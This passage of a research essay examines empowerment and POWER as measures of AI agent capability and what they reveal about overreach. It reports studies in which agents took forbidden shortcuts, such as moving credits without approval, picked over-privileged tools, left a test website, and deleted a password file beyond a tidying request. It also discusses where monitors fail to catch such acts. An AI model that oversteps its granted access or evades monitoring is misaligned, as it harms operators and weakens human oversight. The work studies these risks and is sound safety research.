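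The difference matters if the only rewards are in the left middle room and the right end room. The agent can collect both in the crossed version but only one in the separate version. POWER reflects this. With random rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.5, it is about 0.67 in the crossed version and 0.62 in the separate one.

Turner and colleagues suggest fixing this by measuring how much the agent's actions determine the whole path, not only the final state. The separate version has two possible paths, or 1 bit, and the crossed version has four, or 2 bits. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* also notes that researchers can extend empowerment to sequences of states.

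The suggested repair counts only paths produced by policies that always take the same action in the same state. On the landing, this restriction keeps the score from growing without limit. If the agent could choose a different room on each visit, the number of paths would double every two steps. Because it must choose the same room each time, there are only two paths and the score is 1 bit at every horizon.

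Even the repaired measure would count paths that no goal requires. For example, an agent in one of two connected rooms can stay where it is or move to the other room at each step. Under the restriction, it can stay, move once and then stay, or keep going back and forth. These three paths give log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. But going back and forth is never better than settling in whichever room has the higher reward, so it adds nothing to POWER, which is 2/3 with or without it. Turner and colleagues prefer POWER for problems of this kind because it is based on the value an agent can obtain.

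POWER has its own drawbacks. Someone has to choose which reward functions to average over, which empowerment doesn't require. The two measures also treat extra options differently. Doubling the number of doors in the hall always adds 1 bit of empowerment. Going from four doors to eight raises POWER from 0.80 to about 0.89, but going from 1,000 to 2,000 raises it by only about 0.0005, because the best of 1,000 rooms is already almost as good as a room can be.

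How a measure should treat extra options depends on its purpose. Song and colleagues point out that in a salary negotiation, one strong job offer can be more useful than several poor ones. A measure that only counted offers would give a higher score to the person with the poor ones. A count would be more useful for finding out how many different things, good or bad, an agent might do to a server.

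### Consequences for prediction

The choice of measure affects whether a monitor would notice an agent gaining access. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move back and forth between two states in one step, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. Suppose an agent already has an administrator password, and can log in with one command and log out with another. If γ is 0.99, logging in changes the agent's POWER by at most 0.01, but its one-step empowerment might jump from 1 bit to 10. POWER changes so little because the access was already within reach, so a monitor that has to react to the login itself needs the one-step measure.

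An agent that uses its capacity can also appear to lose it. When the agent in the hall presses a button, it enters a room that it can't leave. Its empowerment falls from 2 bits to 0 and its POWER from 4/5 to 1/2, even though it gets what it wanted. An agent that permanently erased a company's files might likewise have fewer options afterwards. A monitor that checked only for increases in capacity could miss the most harmful thing the agent did.

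Effective empowerment is often the easiest of these quantities to estimate because, as *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* notes, researchers usually have records only of what an agent did, not of what a more capable policy would have done. But an agent that seeks power at every chance scores 0 at the moment of choice, and its score may stay at 0 afterwards. For example, if one of the four rooms contains the controls for the whole building, an agent that always goes there and always throws the same switches in the same order scores 0 both in the hall and at the controls.

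Plasticity wouldn't identify a determined power-seeker either. If half of the directories contain a backup file, an agent that opens every backup it finds has a plasticity of 1 bit, because its response depends on what it sees. An agent that reports every exposed backup to the security team, and otherwise carries on with its work, has the same plasticity.

None of these formulas includes the agent's reason for acting. In Turner and colleagues' definition, whether an action seeks POWER depends only on where it leads. An agent that enters the control room counts as seeking POWER whether it does so because it wants control, because an operator sent it there or because it always presses the third button. Song and colleagues likewise accept that high empowerment doesn't necessarily make an agent power-seeking.

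Spinoza does ask what explains an action, and his definitions separate the agent that follows an order from the agents that act from a fixed habit or a desire for control. They are less help in telling those two agents apart, since a habit and a desire could both belong to an agent's nature. He also gives no procedure for working out how much of an action that nature explains.

An experimenter could learn more by rewiring the buttons so that the first opens the control room and the third opens a cupboard. If both agents know about the change, the one with a fixed habit will still press the third button and walk into the cupboard, while the one that wants to be in the control room will press the first. Before the rewiring, the two agents pressed the same button every time and had the same empowerment, effective empowerment and POWER. The agent that switched buttons might still have wanted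 the control room only because it was the warmest room in the building.

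## What measurements on language model agents show

Song and colleagues built EELMA, the first empowerment estimator for agents that read and write text. It measures effective empowerment, which depends on the actions an agent actually takes, so it needs only records of the agent's runs. Song and colleagues proposed it as a way to compare agents without writing test tasks for them. They expected agents with more effective empowerment to earn more reward, averaged over many goals.

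Older methods count how often each action leads to each state, which works badly with text. A counting program treats "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as different states, although both describe the same square. On a website, the program might never see the same page text twice.

### How EELMA turns text into a score

Each sample EELMA takes from the records contains what the agent observed, what it did next, and what it observed at a later step. EELMA picks the later step at random, usually one not far ahead. An encoder, a network that other researchers had already trained on large amounts of text, turns each piece of text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A small second network shortens each list to 32 numbers.

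Two more networks then learn to score how well a later observation fits the earlier observation alone, and how well it fits the earlier observation and the action together. They are trained to score the observation that actually came later above observations from other runs.

After training, each score approximates the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. Suppose a settings page makes up 2% of all later observations, 10% of those that follow a login page, and 40% of those that follow a login page where the agent typed a particular password. The score without the action is log₂(0.10/0.02), or about 2.32 bits, and the score with the action is log₂(0.40/0.02), or about 4.32 bits. The difference is 2 bits, because typing that password made the settings page four times as likely.

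Averaging these differences over the records gives the estimate:

estimated effective empowerment = average of [φ(o, a)·ψ(o\*) − φ(o)·ψ(o\*)].

Here o is the earlier observation, a is the action and o\* is the later observation. φ and ψ are the two networks, and the dot multiplies their lists of numbers together to give a single score.

Each score also contains an error that disappears only with perfect training and unlimited wrong observations to compare. Song and colleagues cannot guarantee that the two errors cancel, so the estimate can be too high as well as too low.

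### Checks against counting

Counting does work in a small world with fixed wording. Song and colleagues used two such worlds to check EELMA. One was a grid of 25 squares with boxes in the way. The other was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves four disks between three rods without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. GPT-4o-mini played on the grid and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the puzzle.

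EELMA's scores for individual states had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the counted values. A rank correlation is 1 if two lists put the states in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. As expected, an agent shut in by fixed boxes, with only two squares to move between, scored very low. It scored higher with an open route, and higher still when it could push the boxes.

The sizes of the scores matched less well. EELMA's average on the grid was 0.149 bits, compared with 0.134 by counting. On the Tower of Hanoi it was 0.223 bits, compared with 0.295, so EELMA underestimated the agent's influence by about a quarter.

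Song and colleagues then had a small language model reword every observation. On the grid, the counted average fell sharply, to 0.011 bits, while EELMA's stayed at 0.155. On the Tower of Hanoi, EELMA's average also fell sharply, to 0.025 bits. That average is 0.27 bits too low, which implies a typical error of at least 0.27 bits, yet the main text gives only 0.127 bits for the reworded puzzle. The two results are hard to reconcile if they cover the same states. The claim that EELMA can handle varied wording is therefore well supported only on the grid.

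### Empowerment and success at tasks

Song and colleagues also changed the agents while keeping the rules of the same two games. When they removed the instruction to reason before acting, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits on the Tower of Hanoi. Letting the agents remember the previous three steps raised it on the Tower of Hanoi from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits. Reward rose and fell with effective empowerment. Ordinary empowerment in any given position couldn't have changed, because the available moves and their effects were the same.

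They also used WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on working copies of websites. The sites were GitLab (which hosts computer code), Reddit, an online shop and the shop's administration pages. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o3, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. Rewards counted for less the more steps an agent took to earn them.

The rank correlation between effective empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94 on GitLab, Reddit and Shopping Admin. On Shopping there was no relationship. These are the figures for the three OpenAI models:

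| Site | GPT-4o | o3 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 0.51 bits, reward 0.063 | 0.38 bits, reward 0.035 | 0.42 bits, reward 0.032 |
| Reddit | 0.71 bits, reward 0.054 | 0.39 bits, reward 0.032 | 0.42 bits, reward 0.015 |
| Shopping Admin | 0.46 bits, reward 0.069 | 0.36 bits, reward 0.060 | 0.36 bits, reward 0.046 |
| Shopping | 0.69 bits, reward 0.066 | 0.55 bits, reward 0.059 | 0.50 bits, reward 0.070 |

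Much of the agreement on the first three sites comes from GPT-4o, which had the highest score and the highest reward of the three models. The other two, o3 and GPT-4o-mini, are harder to tell apart. On Reddit, o3 completed 17% of its tasks and GPT-4o-mini completed 5%, but o3 had slightly lower empowerment.

On Shopping, GPT-4o-mini earned the most reward but had the least empowerment. Song and colleagues suggest that the hard part of those tasks was reasoning about prices, and that more control over the website wouldn't help with this.

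With all 16 combinations of model and site pooled, the rank correlation fell to 0.39, below the about 0.5 needed for statistical significance at the 5% level with 16 points. It was still higher than the correlations for simpler measures, such as the number of different pages the agent visited, which ranged from −0.38 to 0.16. Effective empowerment therefore seems to be a better guide to ability than variety alone, but it is a rough one, and a company couldn't safely use it to compare agents that work on different websites.

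### High scores from wandering and errors

Qwen did badly on the Reddit tasks, but its empowerment was about as high as that of o3 and GPT-4o-mini. Song and colleagues found that it had left the test site for outside websites in 43 of 106 runs, most often for the real Reddit. Each outside page was another state that its actions had led to, so visiting these pages raised its empowerment without helping with the task.

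They call this "jailbreaking" but attribute it to Qwen confusing the copy with the real site. The score was misleading as a measure of ability. But a safety monitor should detect an agent that leaves its test environment, and the score did reflect how far the agent had gone. The score couldn't show whether Qwen was confused or trying to get out.

A second failure came from τ-bench, in which agents handle customer-service requests by calling software tools. Song and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen2.5. On the airline tasks, effective empowerment rose with size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits, and so did reward. On the retail tasks, where the models passed only 3% to 7% of the time, the order reversed. The smaller models invented tool calls, and each invented call produced a different error message. The agent's choice of call therefore controlled which message came back, so the mutual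 information was high.

The models in these web and tool tests date from 2024 and 2025, and none completed more than 18% of its tasks on any WebArena site. Song and colleagues conclude that the score becomes less informative when every model fails almost all its tasks. They didn't test agents that complete almost all their tasks, which would be more like the agents companies use in late 2026.

### The password experiment

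Song and colleagues switched off the automatic login on the Shopping Admin site to see whether EELMA would detect a gain in access. An agent then had to find the username and password on another page and enter them before starting any of the 182 tasks. The paper's main text calls that page hidden, but the agents' instructions gave its address.

GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 runs when it had a memory of its previous step, and on none of 20 runs without one. GPT-4o-mini failed to log in on all 182 of its runs, even with the memory.

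EELMA then scored each username or password that GPT-4o typed by how much the entry changed what was likely to happen next. Averaged over runs, valid entries scored 0.268 bits and invalid ones −0.094 bits, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.001). For passwords alone, valid entries scored 0.154 bits and invalid ones −0.112 bits.

Valid usernames scored 0.204 bits higher than invalid ones, but this difference was not statistically significant on its own (p = 0.32). GPT-4o typed only 22 invalid usernames, compared with 458 valid ones, so the test could have missed a real difference. Song and colleagues suggest that the password matters more because a valid username achieves nothing if the password is wrong.

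The true value of this quantity can't be negative, and the paper attributes the negative averages to limited data and EELMA's approximations. The gap between valid and invalid entries is therefore better evidence than the size of either score.

The gap also depended on the agent's mistakes. Suppose an agent has one try at a password, and a valid password always works while an invalid one never does. If the agent types a valid password half the time, a valid entry doubles its chance of getting in, from 50% to 100%, and scores log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If it types a valid password 95% of the time, a valid entry scores only log₂(1/0.95), or about 0.07 bits, although it opens the same pages. GPT-4o typed 244 valid passwords and 265 invalid ones, which is close to the best case for the measure, and a more reliable agent would be harder to detect.

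A monitor would also have to distinguish logins from an agent's other actions. Song and colleagues compared only entries they already knew were login attempts, and didn't report how many ordinary clicks scored as high. GPT-4o averaged 0.46 bits per action on the original Shopping Admin site, where it started logged in. The set-ups differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to expect a login at 0.268 bits to stand out.

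Even a perfect detector of this kind would identify the gain in access but not the motive, because every task required the login. No version of the experiment made the login unnecessary or forbidden, so the results can't show how the score would differ between ordinary work and overreach.

In an appendix, Song and colleagues recommend EELMA for "preliminary screening" and for quantifying a tendency to seek power, though they don't equate that tendency with high empowerment. Their only evidence is the password experiment. The experiment gives some support to screening, in which a person would check each flagged action, but not to measuring a tendency, because GPT-4o never had the chance to take access it didn't need.

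### Grading agency in a maze

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, use empowerment to measure how much agency a system has. Their agent is a small simulation, not a language model. It chooses actions based on both what it prefers to observe and how much it expects to learn.

The agent is in a T-shaped maze. One arm, chosen at random, has cheese at the end, and the other has an electric shock. The agent can go left, right, or down to a cue that shows which side has the cheese. Once it enters an arm, it can't leave.

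At the start, the agent expects an even chance of cheese or shock in either arm, so it effectively has two options, an arm or the cue, and its empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Once it is stuck in an arm, every action leads to the same observation and its empowerment is 0. After it has seen the cue, it can choose between cheese, shock and another look at the cue, so its empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. Wilson and colleagues call these three cases intermediate, low and high agency.

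Empowerment here is calculated from what the agent believes its actions will do, so learning raises it. Potential empowerment is also separated from actual empowerment, much as other researchers separate empowerment from effective empowerment. An agent that likes cheese will always go to the cue and then to the cheese, so its actual empowerment is 0.

Wilson and colleagues therefore grade agency by potential empowerment. They also argue that people can govern a zero-agency system only by external constraints, while a high-agency system needs controls that work through its preferences. The simulation gives little support for this, because all three grades describe the same agent in different places. A very capable agent in a locked room would score 0, but its designers could still change its preferences.

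The grades also depend on what the agent can observe. In the standard version of the maze, the agent can see its own position as well, so every action leads to a different observation and empowerment is at its maximum from the start. Wilson and colleagues suggest counting only the observations the agent has preferences about.

### How often agents take more than they need

Other researchers measure directly how often agents take access, money or authority beyond what their task requires. Each study counts something different:

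| Study | What it counts | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | Taking a shortcut, usually a forbidden one | 0% (Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5) | 17.3% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| *PropensityBench* | Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 10.5% (o3) | 79.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

The very high rates in *PropensityBench* partly reflect its design. The safe tool always returns an error, so an agent can finish the task only by using the forbidden one. The agent also receives up to 12 increasingly urgent messages telling it to finish. The average rate was 18.6% without these messages and 46.9% with them.

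Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues used ordinary office work with no such messages. They point out that earlier tests, including the one Yufei He and colleagues published in 2025, often covered a single kind of behaviour or put the model under unusual pressure.

In one task, the agent had to keep a cloud service from slowing down for lack of budget, and the official way to get more credits was blocked. GLM-5.1 used a transfer tool to take 500 credits from another team without the required approval. GPT-5.5 had the same tool but didn't use it, and instead reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

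When agents had permission to take the shortcut, they took it in about 8% of runs if it helped with the task and in about 0.5% if it didn't. Telling the agent that success was critical did not change the rate. A researcher reviewed the records with a model's help and found that the agent had tried the official route first in 74 of 83 clear cases. This looks more like persistence at the task than a general tendency to acquire resources.

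GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each took no shortcuts in 168 runs, but this doesn't establish that their true rates are zero. A model that takes shortcuts in 1% of runs would have about an 18% chance of taking none in 168.

### The same tools and different choices

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) removed differences in access. Each of their 544 scenarios gives the agent six tools, any of which can complete the task. Three have ordinary permissions and three have more than the task needs. For example, to change an employee's manager, the agent can use the normal personnel form or write directly to the company database.

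Each ordinary tool returns a temporary error the first time an agent uses it. The measure is how often the agent uses a more powerful tool before it has tried all the ordinary ones. Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B reached 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

Errors made agents more likely to choose a more powerful tool. GPT-5.2 chose one straight away in five scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

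If each of the six tools had a distinguishable effect, every model in this test would start with the same one-step empowerment, log₂ 6 or about 2.58 bits. Empowerment therefore couldn't distinguish a model that overreaches in two thirds of scenarios from one that almost never does. Effective empowerment wouldn't reliably distinguish them either, because it is 0 for any model that always picks one tool, whichever tool that is.

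Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same scenarios on eight models. They added a note to each tool's description showing how much authority the tool carried, such as "administer, cost 9/10", and a sentence to the agent's instructions explaining the notes. Together, these changes lowered the rate of over-privileged tool selection by up to 19.3 percentage points, about half. A note of the same length about response times had no such effect.

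For most models, the note alone mainly delayed the use of powerful tools until the agent had tried the ordinary ones. It worked better when Parkinson and colleagues also instructed the agent to use as little authority as it could. In the best case, the share of scenarios that an agent completed without any powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%, even though the tools' capabilities stayed the same throughout.

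A tool's name can matter as much as its description in determining whether an agent uses it. In *PropensityBench*, OpenAI's o4-mini used forbidden tools in 15.8% of scenarios when their names sounded harmful and in 59.3% when the names sounded harmless. The tools did the same thing under either name, and the instructions still warned against using them.

How often an agent oversteps also depends on the software that runs the model. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless requests and recorded anything they did beyond what was asked. In one scenario, the user asks an agent to tidy a folder, and the agent oversteps if it also deletes the only copy of the company's database password. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, agents overstepped in 27.7% of runs in the program Claude Code and in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, a program that stops to ask before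 it continues. OpenHands agents completed slightly more of their tasks on average, so getting less done doesn't explain their lower rate.

A monitor that checked only for gains in empowerment would miss the deleted password. Qu and colleagues instead define in advance what each request authorises and flag anything beyond it. Their automatic check caught every violation a human reviewer found in a sample of 50 runs, though about a quarter of its flags were false alarms.

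### Whether more capable models overreach more

A search of work published up to December 2026 found no study that measured both empowerment and the rate of overreach in the same agents. The nearest comparison is in *PropensityBench*, which found a very weak correlation (about 0.10) between models' rates of using forbidden tools and their scores on LMArena, a ranking of general language ability.

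The paper's graph caption says that more capable models used forbidden tools slightly more often, but its text says they were slightly safer. With only 12 models, the true correlation between capability and forbidden tool use could be moderately strong in either direction. The models at the two extremes of the table, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were both among the most capable of their time.

LMArena also measures something different from empowerment, since a model that writes excellent chat answers may have no tools, while a weak model may have an administrator password. To find out whether empowerment predicts overreach, researchers would have to vary an agent's access, measure its empowerment each time, and count how often it took more than its task required.

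An agent's capacity can still limit the harm it does, whatever it is inclined to do. In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed a risk report in which the AI company Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models to be low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and not because of their safeguards or alignment training.

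Using capacity this way requires no assumptions about the models' goals. An agent that would succeed in only one of 1,000 attempts to disable its monitoring is unlikely to do much harm that way, even if it tries occasionally. If a later version would succeed nine times in ten, lack of capacity barely limits the harm, and the risk depends on how often the agent tries.
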